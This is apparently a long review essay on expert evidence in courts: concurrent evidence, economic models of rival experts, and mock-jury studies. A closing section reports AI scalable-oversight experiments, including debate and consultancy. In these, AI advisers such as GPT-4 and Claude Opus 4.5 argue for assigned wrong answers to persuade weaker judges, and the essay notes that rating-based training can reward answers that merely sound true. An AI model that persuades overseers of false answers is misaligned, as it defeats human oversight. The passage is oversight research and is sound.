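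Many lawyers and judges still have limited experience of concurrent evidence. KordaMentha's *ABA Concurrent Evidence Practices* (2021) reports a survey of Australian barristers, judges, experts and other lawyers, conducted by the consultancy and the Australian Bar Association. More than 60 per cent of respondents had encountered concurrent evidence fewer than ten times, although more than 60 per cent had spent over 15 years in their current role.

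These studies measured satisfaction, time and how clearly people thought the evidence came across, not whether courts reached the right decision more often. To measure accuracy, researchers would need disputes where the right answer could later be established independently, and few civil cases allow that. Downes dismissed favourable reports about single experts because there was "no way of testing whether the conclusions are correct". The same objection applies to favourable reports about concurrent evidence, although with two experts the judge can at least test each opinion against the other.

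### Edmond's criticism

Supporters of concurrent evidence have claimed it makes experts less partisan and easier to understand. Justice Peter Heerey of the Federal Court, for example, argued that moving an expert out of a party's camp and next to a respected colleague tends to reduce partisanship. Edmond thinks this argument relies on an outdated picture of scientists.

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Scientists were supposed to judge claims by impersonal standards, share their findings, put aside their own interests and treat every claim sceptically. Edmond argues that the judges treated something like this ideal as a description of how experts behave when lawyers leave them alone. He cites Ian Mitroff, who studied NASA scientists in the early 1970s and found that some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and clung to favourite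 theories despite the evidence. Even with technically competent staff, leading medical journals do not rely on scientific colleagues alone to control bias. They also require authors to disclose conflicts of interest and to register clinical trials in advance.

Edmond also points out that in a traditional trial, opposing experts often sit in the courtroom and listen to each other. He doubts that moving them a few yards and letting them reply on the same day will change how they behave.

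This is a strong objection to the idea that experts become impartial in each other's company. But concurrent evidence could discourage some partisan claims even if the experts stayed just as partisan. An engineer who values his reputation has good reason not to make a claim that the person beside him can refute within a minute. This should work best against plain mistakes, such as forgetting the overflow, and less well when the partisan answer is also respectable. For example, a colleague could disagree with an expert's score for lack of remorse on the psychopathy checklist, but would find it hard to show that the score was wrong.

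Published cases show that a colleague's presence does not always restrain experts. In one case about a planning decision, each side's experts thought the other side's data and methods were useless, and the court saw no sign that either respected the other's competence. In another, the experts could not agree on what they had said at their own meetings. Justice Harrison wrote that the session in a third case "degenerated into an interdisciplinary brawl". These cases show only that the method sometimes fails, which most of its supporters would accept.

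Edmond's more original worry is that lawyers who can't attend the experts' meeting have more reason to choose experts who will concede nothing damaging there. The reform could therefore favour the experienced professional witnesses whom Woolf disliked. Edmond does not show that this has happened, but choosing experts this way would make sense for a lawyer who wants to win. In any case, lawyers choose the experts before the experts meet, so having them give evidence together can't undo the effects of that choice.

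Edmond carried out more than fifty formal interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court workers in New South Wales, and observed hearings for months during 2007 and 2008. Lawyers on average disliked concurrent evidence, especially the way it varied from judge to judge. Experts generally liked it but had more doubts about the meetings held beforehand. One barrister said that when experts spoke to each other in the witness box, it was usually to borrow a pencil. Edmond chose the quotations he published to bring out views missing from the judges' speeches, so the quotations show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

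He still concludes that the method can improve communication and help judges understand the evidence, which is the best-supported part of the judges' case.

### Confident experts and easy agreement

An expert may also win because he is a better talker. The economist Henry Ergas worried that confident or assertive people would dominate these sessions, and that a lack of time would keep the discussion superficial. A barrister made a similar complaint to Edmond. The Federal Court of Australia's practice note accepts that this can happen and requires the judge not to let one expert overwhelm another.

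Rares replies that he has seen little written criticism from experts who felt that a colleague had outperformed them, and knows of no anecdotes about it. He admits that this is weak evidence, because people rarely explain in public why they did badly. Edmond gives another reason for caution: experts who praise the procedure to a judge are talking to someone with power over them. But ordinary cross-examination also favours confident witnesses, and a shy engineer may do better explaining a calculation to a colleague than answering a hostile barrister.

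It is harder for a judge to see how confidence affects the experts' private meeting. Suppose two equally reliable engineers arrive with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and one gives way. The agreed answer is probably right if he gave way because the other showed him a mistake, but it still has only a 50 per cent chance of being right if he was just tired or less assertive. The joint report might contain the same sentence in either case.

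Experts may also have reasons of their own to agree. Edmond notes that a joint report can spare them cross-examination while they are still paid for their preparation. Three neurosurgeons meeting in private might prefer not to expose their profession to criticism. One expert was amazed that opposing experts were always happy to leave the first draft to him or her, since "you take control of the whole process". Once experts have agreed, the parties will find it hard to learn how they did so or to reopen the point.

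Rares sees frequent agreement in joint reports as evidence that experts remain independent of the parties who hired them. It is some evidence, since an engineer who abandons his client's best argument is clearly not following the client's instructions. But an expert who is independent of the client may still agree out of deference to a colleague.

Under the code of conduct, an expert who has given a party a report for use in court and then changes his mind on an important point must write a supplementary report with his reasons. In a judge-alone trial for dangerous driving in New South Wales, the experts' joint report identified where one of them had changed his opinion. Disclosing a change lets a judge ask why the expert made it. This safeguard is weaker if the experts meet before they have reached final opinions, which the practice note also allows, because the judge may never learn that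 they initially disagreed.

Agreement also means less if both experts relied on the same faulty help. Since April 2026, the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) has required witnesses to disclose the use of generative AI to summarise or analyse information behind their opinions. If both engineers had used the same AI tool to summarise the maintenance records, and it had left out the blocked drain, the judge would learn very little about the drain from their agreement.

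Concurrent evidence also helps a party less if they can't afford an expert. If the design firm calls three engineers and the owner calls none, the judge will hear only the firm's side discuss the roof. A joint expert would serve the owner better, and so might a court-appointed one if the firm paid.

Geoffrey Davies, a retired Queensland appeal judge, raised the hardest problem to answer. He feared that the judge could be left with convincing but opposite opinions from two equally qualified experts, neither of whom had been shaken. Learned Hand had made essentially the same objection to rival experts a century earlier. Rares accepts that the method may not help in patent cases that depend entirely on a conflict within a technical field, and suggests that an assessor may be better. Heerey had appointed one to sit with him in a patent case in the 1990s, at the parties' expense.

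## Models and mock trials comparing neutral and rival experts

Since trials seldom reveal which expert was right, economists build models in which they specify the truth, then work out what a judge would learn from rival or neutral experts. Psychologists have shown volunteers a staged trial with different kinds of expert and compared their reactions. The models greatly simplify how people behave, and most of the mock trials measure persuasion rather than accuracy, but both methods can separate causes that are mixed in real cases.

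### When competition brings out the facts

A common defence of rival experts is that each side will tell the court whatever the other leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when this is true. In their model, the decision-maker can verify what the parties report, so the parties can mislead by withholding information but not by lying.

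A judge sometimes needs to hear from only one party. Suppose the design firm alone holds ten yearly inspection records for the warehouse drain, and wants to show that the drain was often blocked. A judge who knows that ten records exist, and knows what the firm wants, can assume that any missing record shows a clear drain. The firm then gains nothing by hiding records, and the judge learns what all ten show without hearing from the owner. For this to work, the judge must know both which records to ask for and what to infer if one is missing.

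Many judges won't know how many records exist. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition alone is generally not enough to protect a decision-maker who is poorly informed or unsophisticated. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and scepticism. Whenever the judge is heading for the wrong decision, the side that would lose by it has a reason to produce the fact that corrects it. The owner, for example, will produce every record that shows a clear drain if he has copies.

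This argument fails if both sides want to hide the same fact. For example, the owner and the design firm might both have ignored a council inspector's warning about the roof, and neither would want to mention it. The argument also fails if only one side has the records, because the other side can't produce them.

The hardest requirement for expert evidence to meet is that the judge can verify the information. Vaccari (2023) notes that information is often not fully verifiable and that misreporting it may be feasible. A photograph of the drain comes close to the verifiable information that Milgrom and Roberts assume. But if an engineer says that sound joints can fail in extreme cold, the judge can verify only that the engineer holds this opinion, not that it is right. The model therefore gives a good reason to let both sides search for documents, tests and photographs, but a much weaker reason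 to expect the truth from two contradictory opinions.

### Why advocates may search harder

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason to prefer two partisan experts to one neutral expert for finding evidence. They assume that nobody can observe how hard an expert searches, so any reward can depend only on the decision that follows.

Suppose one piece of evidence might help the owner and another might help the design firm, and a search for either succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the judge sees only one, the side it helps wins. If the judge sees both or neither, the case looks evenly balanced and the judge orders a compromise.

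Consider first a neutral engineer who does both searches. Paying her a bonus for a compromise would be a mistake, because she could collect it without searching at all. She therefore earns a bonus only when one side wins. One search gives her a 40 per cent chance of that, and two searches give her a chance of:

2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

The second search adds only 8 percentage points, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what she has already found. If her first search succeeds, she will want to stop.

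Now suppose that each side has its own engineer, who earns a bonus only if that side wins. The owner's engineer has no chance of a bonus unless she searches. If she does, and the firm's engineer searches too, her chance is:

0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

If a search takes effort worth $2,400, a $10,000 bonus is enough to get each partisan to search. The neutral would need a $30,000 bonus to make the second search. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would persuade her to make both.

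The assumption about pay is less realistic for court-appointed experts, who usually charge for their time and write a report that the parties can criticise. Sidak's fee in the *Brandeis* case, for example, did not depend on who won. Professional pride may also make a neutral expert thorough. The argument is more convincing for evidence that is hard to find and whose absence nobody would notice, such as an obscure test of cold steel.

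The breast-implant litigation fits this division of labour, since the parties supplied nearly all the studies that Pointer's panel found. But those parties had a lot of money at stake, and in a small claim both sides might do little searching.

In a model by the economist Dur, competition also makes political advisers less willing to produce information. Dur still finds that a policy maker does better with a political adviser than with an equally expensive private consultant, as long as the adviser is not too biased. So a reason to use a partisan may not justify using two who oppose each other.

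### When each side picks the best of five experts

Parties select their experts, and a lay decision-maker may not allow for this. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that makes this mistake. Each side pays to produce statistical evidence and presents only part of it, but the jury treats what it sees as a random sample. Although the jury also starts with a bias, it still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

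A later paper by Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compares two ways of estimating the truth. In the adversarial system, the estimate depends on the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence. In an idealised inquisitorial system, where a neutral official gathers the evidence, the estimate is the average of a sample. The parties have better information, but the official is neutral, and neither system is always better.

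The warehouse case can show how two biased selections may cancel out. Suppose the remaining question is how much load a sound joint can bear in extreme cold, and the true answer is 210 kilograms per square metre. The load was about 200, so sound joints would have held. These joints were therefore too weak, and the owner should win. Suppose also that engineers' honest estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on 210 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 190 and 230.

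Each side consults five engineers and calls the one whose estimate helps it most. The highest of five such estimates is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the truth, and the lowest is equally far below it. The average gap between the two witnesses is:

1.163 + 1.163 = 2.33 standard deviations

On average, the owner's engineer would estimate about 233 kilograms and the firm's about 187, a gap of about 47 kilograms. Both engineers look biased toward their clients, though neither has lied or slanted an estimate.

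The midpoint between them is on average exactly right. It still varies from case to case, because the variance of the highest or lowest of five estimates is 0.448. The standard deviation of the midpoint is:

√(0.448 + 0.448) / 2 = 0.47

This error is less than half that of one neutral engineer, whose estimate has a standard deviation of 1. It is close to the error of the average of five neutral engineers' estimates, which is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

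Now suppose the design firm has more money, and consults twenty engineers while the owner consults two. The lowest of twenty estimates averages 1.867 standard deviations below the truth, and the highest of two averages only 0.564 above it. The midpoint is too low by:

(1.867 − 0.564) / 2 = 0.65 standard deviations

That is 13 kilograms, which lowers the average midpoint to 197. A judge who used that figure would conclude that sound joints would have failed under 200 kilograms, and the owner would wrongly lose.

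The table gives the results in standard deviations. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily and includes any bias.

| Arrangement | Average gap between witnesses | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral expert | None | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average of five neutral experts | None | 0 | 0.45 |
| Midpoint, each side consults five | 2.33 | 0 | 0.47 |
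| Midpoint, one side consults twenty and the other two | 2.43 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The lopsided midpoint has a smaller typical error than one neutral engineer, but its errors nearly always help the same side. If the true strength is 210, the owner should win, but the midpoint falls below 200 about 62 per cent of the time and the owner loses. If the true strength is 190, the firm should win, and the owner wrongly wins only about 1 per cent of the time. A single neutral engineer would be wrong about 31 per cent of the time in either case. If both cases are equally common, the two methods make almost the same number of mistakes overall, but the neutral's mistakes don't depend on which side could afford more engineers.

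The five-against-five result is also less impressive because the two sides paid ten engineers and the judge heard from only two. Averaging all ten estimates would have reduced the error to 0.32. Averaging five neutral estimates would have been about as accurate as the midpoint and cost half as much. Expert shopping looks efficient here only because the usual alternative is one neutral expert.

### What breaks the result

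The midpoint does well in this example because the judge uses both estimates. A judge who adopts one witness's figure has a typical error of 1.34, or about 27 kilograms, which is larger than the error of one neutral engineer. This is an argument against telling judges never to compromise, at least when both sides have searched equally hard and the judge can find no mistake in either figure.

A judge would find it hard to confirm that both sides searched equally. As the table shows, the average gap between the witnesses is almost the same whether each side consults five engineers or one consults twenty and the other two, so the judge can't detect the richer side's advantage from the size of the gap. A judge who knew how many engineers each side consulted could correct the midpoint by 0.65 standard deviations, leaving a typical error of 0.49. To do this, the judge would need the disclosure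 that lawyers would have to make under blind expertise, and some idea of how widely engineers normally disagree.

An error that all the experts share is worse, because consulting more of them does not remove it. If every engineer relies on a published table that overstates the strength of cold steel by 20 kilograms, both the midpoint and the average of any number of neutral estimates will be 20 kilograms too high on average. If shared errors vary from case to case as widely as individual ones, the typical error rises to 1.41 for one neutral, 1.11 for the five-against-five midpoint and 1.10 for the average of five neutrals, and most of the benefit of hearing more experts is lost. The arson investigators in the Willingham case shared this kind of error.

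Adding exaggeration to selection favours the side that exaggerates more. If both engineers shift their estimates by 15 kilograms in their clients' favour, the midpoint does not move. If only the firm's engineer does so, it falls by 7.5 kilograms. Adversarial allegiance could likewise cancel out between two equally biased experts, but not if one was scrupulous. *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, by Emons and Fluet, offers some reassurance. In its model, misrepresenting evidence is costly for the parties, and each distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. The model also implies that an arbiter should hear both parties when the cost of testimony is low, one when it is higher, and neither when it is very high.

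The result changes most when the court asks a yes-or-no question. Suppose that the right answer to "Can sound joints fail at 200 kilograms?" is yes, and that each engineer independently has a 70 per cent chance of saying so. Each side again consults five. The design firm needs somebody to say yes, and the owner needs somebody to say no. The chance that each finds at least one supporter is:

- for the firm, 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998;
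- for the owner, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832.

In 83 per cent of such cases the judge therefore hears one engineer on each side and learns almost nothing about the fact that most engineers would say yes. If the judge tosses a coin when both sides have an engineer, and otherwise believes the only witness, the decision is right about 58 per cent of the time. One neutral engineer would be right 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of five neutral engineers would be right 84 per cent of the time.

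For a yes-or-no question, even a single neutral expert is better than two witnesses chosen by the parties, unless the judge can learn something from the witnesses' arguments. The judge can easily recover some of the lost information by asking each engineer at what load they would expect a sound joint to fail, and how uncertain that figure is, instead of asking only whether it could fail at 200.

### Rival readings of the same evidence

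In the studies discussed so far, experts report honest estimates and lawyers choose among them. Parties can also interpret the evidence in ways that suit them. In merger cases, for example, opposing economists build models to predict how much prices will rise if two companies combine, and lay tribunals must decide which model is more credible. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) study a trial in which everyone has the same evidence and the two sides compete to explain it.

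In their model, each side proposes an explanation that implies a level of damages, and the court prefers the explanation that makes the evidence more likely. If the court can compare the two perfectly, both sides propose the best explanation. A plaintiff who asked for more, or a defendant who offered less, would lose to an opponent whose explanation fitted the evidence slightly better. The court therefore gets the right answer without constructing an explanation itself.

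If a court sometimes misjudges the comparison, both sides have a reason to stretch the evidence. A more extreme claim is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does, so each side weighs the chance of winning against the size of the gain. To justify assuming that courts make such mistakes, Froeb and colleagues cite the statistician Irving Good. Good thought that the smallest change in odds people could reasonably perceive in everyday life was from even to about five to four, or from a probability of 50 per cent to 56 per cent.

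Froeb and colleagues work through an example with two pieces of evidence. If the largest possible award is $1 million, the evidence points to damages of $200,000 and $500,000, and the explanation that fits best implies $349,000. The outcome is as follows:

| | Damages | Distance from the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's claim | $507,000 | $158,000 too high |
| Defendant's claim | $253,000 | $96,000 too low |
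| Average award | $362,000 | $13,000 too high |

The plaintiff wins 43 per cent of the time. The evidence is below the middle of the range, so it favours the defendant but leaves the plaintiff more room to exaggerate. The plaintiff also does best by claiming that the evidence is not very informative, since a vague explanation is harder to contradict. Froeb and colleagues call this an "obfuscation strategy". An engineer would do something similar by saying that tests of cold steel vary too much to be relied on much, and then proposing an extreme figure.

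The bias of $13,000 is small, but it is an average. If the court picks one of the two claims, each award is either $96,000 too low or $158,000 too high. The court could make smaller errors by awarding an average of the two claims, weighted by how well each fits the evidence. In the model, this doesn't change the bias.

An automatic midpoint would be much worse. When the court gives both claims equal weight regardless of the evidence, neither side loses anything by exaggerating, so the defendant proposes $0 and the plaintiff proposes $1 million. The midpoint is $500,000, about $151,000 above the best explanation. The Tax Court's warning in *Buffalo Tool & Die* that it might adopt one side's figure makes sense as a way to discourage such exaggeration. The earlier result in favour of the midpoint applies only when lawyers have to choose among honest estimates and cannot invent extreme ones.

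The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing the explanations or receives more evidence. In simulations with 2 to 100 pieces of evidence, and 250 random sets for each number, both sides' claims moved toward the truth as the amount of evidence grew. These results give some support to joint reports and concurrent evidence, which may help a judge see which explanation fits better but would not help a judge who still can't tell.

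The model probably makes neutral experts look better than they are. Froeb and colleagues compare the rival parties with an ideal court that always finds the best explanation for itself, but a real neutral economist may misread the evidence or belong to one school of thought. The model also assumes that everyone has all the evidence from the start, so it leaves out any benefit from partisans searching for it.

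### Mock jurors and the court's expert

Judges have worried that jurors will believe a court-appointed expert too readily. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) tested this in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* with 686 registered voters, who watched a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated in juries and 146 were alternates who did not.

The researchers varied the expert testimony in three ways. It was about either rape trauma syndrome (the psychological after-effects of rape) or a polygraph test, it was either adversarial or nonadversarial (given by a court-appointed expert), and it was either one-sided or balanced. This produced eight versions of the trial, and a ninth group saw no expert.

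Jurors did not give more weight to the court-appointed expert. Using one also did not lower their opinion of the trial's fairness or the judge's competence, which should reassure judges who fear appearing to interfere. However, deliberating jurors responded less to the content of the court-appointed expert's testimony than to the content of adversarial testimony. Whether the evidence was one-sided or balanced made less difference to them when the expert was court-appointed.

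Jurors may examine testimony less closely when they have no partisan motive to look for, or when no opposing lawyer has an interest in attacking it. Brekke and colleagues' results do not establish either explanation, but they suggest that juror inattention may be as much of a risk with a neutral expert as deference. Warning jurors not to give the expert extra weight would not make them more attentive.

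Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found mock jurors more willing to follow a court-appointed expert. The jurors heard a civil case about a plaintiff injured in a car accident. In some versions, only the two sides' medical experts testified. In others, a court-appointed doctor also testified and agreed with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, while the defendant was either an individual or a corporation.

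The jurors sided with the court's doctor in every version except when the doctor favoured a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall discuss this in terms of the mental shortcuts people use to evaluate persuasive information. Jurors who did not understand the medicine could still have produced these results if they followed a rule such as "trust the expert whom the court chose" and made an exception out of sympathy for an injured person against a company.

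The two experiments tested different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Cooper and Hall's doctor joined two opposing experts, so jurors who could not choose between those two could use the third to break the tie. Brekke and colleagues compared nonadversarial testimony with adversarial testimony. The tie-breaking case is closer to how judges in the 1993 study described many of their appointments. Courts in that study nearly always reached the result that the appointed expert supported.

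Neither experiment can show whether jurors *should* have followed the court's expert. If neutral doctors are usually right, the jurors who followed one in the accident case used a sensible shortcut, and those who did not because the defendant was a company were mistaken. To measure how well jurors judge, an experiment must include something in the evidence that ought to change the verdict.

### Better judgement or more doubt

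Research on eyewitnesses supplies such a feature, because psychologists know a good deal about when witnesses make mistakes. Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, describe a review of 128 studies with 16,950 participants. Disguises, the length of time a witness saw a face and the delay before identification were among the factors that affected how well people recognised faces. A witness's confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, but mock jurors tended to rely on it and ignore those other factors.

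An expert who explains this research might help jurors distinguish strong identifications from weak ones, or might just make them doubt every witness. Penrod and Cutler call the first effect sensitivity and the second scepticism. Suppose 60 per cent of jurors believe a witness whether she saw the robber in good conditions or bad. If expert testimony reduces belief to 40 per cent in both conditions, it has produced only scepticism. If the testimony raises belief to 70 per cent in good conditions and reduces it to 40 per cent in bad ones, it has produced sensitivity.

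Many earlier experiments could not show whether expert testimony made jurors more sceptical of all eyewitnesses or better at telling accurate ones from inaccurate ones, because they did not vary the quality of the eyewitness evidence and the presence of an expert independently. One experiment varied them independently, using videotapes of 108 witnesses whose accuracy the researchers knew. Witnesses in the least accurate group had been right 33 per cent of the time, and those in the most accurate group 74 per cent. After hearing about five and a half minutes of expert testimony, jurors believed witnesses less often. They also appeared to become somewhat better at telling the groups apart, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

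Cutler, Penrod and Dexter then ran a larger test with 538 undergraduates and twenty versions of a videotaped robbery trial. In the bad conditions, the robber wore a disguise and showed a weapon, the witness identified him after fourteen days, and the police gave suggestive instructions at the line-up. In the good conditions, he wore no disguise and hid the weapon, the delay was two days, and the instructions were neutral. The witness was either 80 or 100 per cent confident. In most versions a defence expert testified, and the prosecutor cross-examined him vigorously, pointing out his fee and the limits of laboratory research.

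The expert made jurors more sensitive to the conditions and less reliant on the witness's confidence, without simply making them more sceptical. Further experiments compared different sources of advice:

| Source of advice | Sensitivity | Scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| Defence expert | Some | None |
| Court-appointed expert | None | Yes |
| Opposing experts | Largest effect | Largest effect |
| Judge's instructions | No benefit | No benefit |

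These findings favour rival experts. The court-appointed expert made jurors more doubtful but no better at judging the witness, while two opposing experts improved their judgement the most. But jurors who heard opposing experts also became more doubtful in general, so some reliable witnesses would have lost credibility too. The experts in these trials were also commenting on another witness's evidence, which jurors could assess for themselves once they knew what mattered.

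Opposing experts seem to help less when jurors must judge the experts' own science. In its 1993 decision on expert evidence, the US Supreme Court treated an opposing expert as a safeguard against junk science. One experiment tested this with a written trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The transcript included either no reply, standard testimony from a prosecution expert, or prosecution testimony that specifically addressed the quality of the defence expert's methods.

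The opposing expert made participants sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at noticing flaws. They voted to convict more often when a prosecution expert testified, whether or not that expert discussed the methods and whether or not the defence research was sound. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett went on to run three studies of why the safeguard had failed. She noted that people can learn to make more sophisticated judgements about scientific quality, although an opposing expert's criticism may not be enough to teach them.

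These results may differ because the jurors had different tasks. A juror who learns that a disguise makes mistakes more likely can check whether the robber wore one, while a juror who learns that a study lacked a proper control group must understand why that matters and decide whether the other expert has answered the criticism. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the experiments also differed in their materials and participants. Because the experiments compared neutral experts with conventional party experts, they offer only indirect evidence about experts who question each other in the same session.

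In the warehouse case, the owner's engineer can point out that the firm's cold-steel test used a weaker grade of steel than the roof did. That is like the disguise, because the judge can compare the grade in the test report with the grade on the delivery note. If the engineers instead argue about whether the test's statistical analysis was valid, the judge may distrust them both, which would favour the design firm because the owner bears the burden of proof.

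## Experiments with AI advisers and human judges

AI researchers have run experiments to find out whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Unlike most mock trials, these experiments measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. In a typical experiment, one or two advisers, usually AI models, argue about a question whose answer the researchers know. A less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, then chooses between two answers.

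### Debate and consultancy

Companies train AI assistants partly on human ratings. People compare a model's answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds true, the training rewards sounding true.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems on human judges' verdicts in debates. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Defenders of competing party experts make much the same argument.

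To test whether a second adviser helps, researchers usually compare the two-adviser setup with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. In most experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half.

### Questions about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared the two arrangements using science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The judges answered difficult questions about a story based on what the advisers told them. In the main experiment the advisers were also human, and many came from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software marked genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words appeared in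 the story.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities and charged for extra rounds:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who had assigned the right answer a probability of 80 per cent would need to raise it to about 83 per cent for one more round to be worthwhile.

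Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with two debaters and 74 per cent with one consultant. The debates were also about a third shorter. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In consultancy, 52 per cent of the mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do more.

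The experiment had only 19 participants, who served as both advisers and judges, and six of them belonged to the research team. The researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, so the two sets of results come from partly different periods. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage with AI advisers. They used a newer version of GPT-4 and had software pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. The judges, who included 21 trained people, again answered questions about stories they could not read.

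| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% right | 54% | 76% |

As the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, the AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This is encouraging for debate, because anyone choosing a human or AI advocate will tend to choose a persuasive one.

Judges in both experiments had genuine quotations to rely on, much like the verifiable facts in Milgrom and Roberts's model, so the results are weaker evidence about disputes in which the judge has only the advisers' word.

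### Why a consultant is not a neutral expert

A consultant with an assigned side resembles a lone party expert. In the warehouse case, the judge would hear only the owner's engineer, and the owner would have told the engineer which conclusion to defend. A court-appointed expert or a single joint expert has no conclusion to defend. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore evidence that two partisan experts are better than one, but not that they are better than a neutral expert.

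A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an adviser recommends the right answer with probability *r*. The judge accepts right advice with probability *a* and rejects wrong advice with probability *b*. Then:

judge's accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

In these experiments the researchers fix *r* at 0.5. If *a* is 0.90 and *b* is 0.58, the judge is right 74 per cent of the time, which matches the consultancy result of Michael and colleagues. Now suppose that the same judge consults an adviser who tries to give the right answer and succeeds 90 per cent of the time:

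0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.868

The judge is now right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent with debate. With these invented values of *a* and *b*, any adviser who is right more than about 81 per cent of the time would lead to more accurate judgments than the debate.

In practice, *a* and *b* would change as well. Judges who know that an adviser is usually right will probably question it less and miss more of its mistakes. The adviser will also tend to make its mistakes on the hardest questions, where a judge is least likely to notice them.

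Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested an arrangement closer to a neutral adviser, although all their judges were AI models. They used nine sets of questions, on subjects such as reading, mathematics, logic and the interpretation of images. When they assigned the consultant a side to argue, debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. They acknowledged that consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

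They then looked only at the consultancies in which the consultant argued for the answer the same model gave when simply asked the question. This subset, which they called open consultancy, imitates a consultant that picks its own answer. They did the same for debate, in which an opponent argued against the model's own answer. The model's own answer was right on 88 per cent of the questions about a hidden text, 84 per cent of the other written questions and 71 per cent of the questions with images.

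Debate's overall lead disappeared or reversed. On questions about the hidden texts, judges were more accurate with the consultant. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate or the consultant, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate. But judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer when an opponent attacked it. In open consultancy, they found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

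The choice between the two therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to accept a bad answer or to reject a good one. An opponent helps the judge reject bad answers but also leads the judge to reject some good ones. If the adviser is usually right, the judge sees many more good answers than bad ones and has more chances to reject a good one by mistake.

Even a consultant that picks its own answer is not fully neutral, because it is instructed to persuade the judge. It resembles a party expert who believes in the client's case. A court-appointed expert can say that the evidence is weak, explain what would change her mind, or report that competent specialists disagree, but a consultant instructed to persuade has little reason to do any of these things.

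Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate clearly helped most judges when the advisers had a text that the judges lacked. On the other written questions, debate gave little or no benefit to judges weaker than the debaters. Judges who could read the hidden text themselves did better than judges who heard about it in a debate. An adviser who shows the judge the decisive evidence may be more useful than a contest between advocates.

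### Ten unfamiliar topics

In October 2026 a larger experiment tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed judgements by 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, exoplanets and "mirror" molecules, whose structures are mirror images of those found in nature.

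Each participant first chose between a true and a false statement about a general topic, such as whether people had managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair about supersonic aircraft concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted an existing market. The false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

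Participants then either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant for three rounds. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 played every adviser and argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned. Debaters could use at most 100 words a turn. Finally, participants chose again. In one version they answered a different question on the same general topic, which tested whether what they had learned carried over.

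| Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after debate (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate (72 groups of three) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from ordinary debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The gain on related questions was not, so it is only weak evidence that the lessons of a debate carry over.

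Debate and consultancy differed most clearly in how people changed their minds. After the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73.

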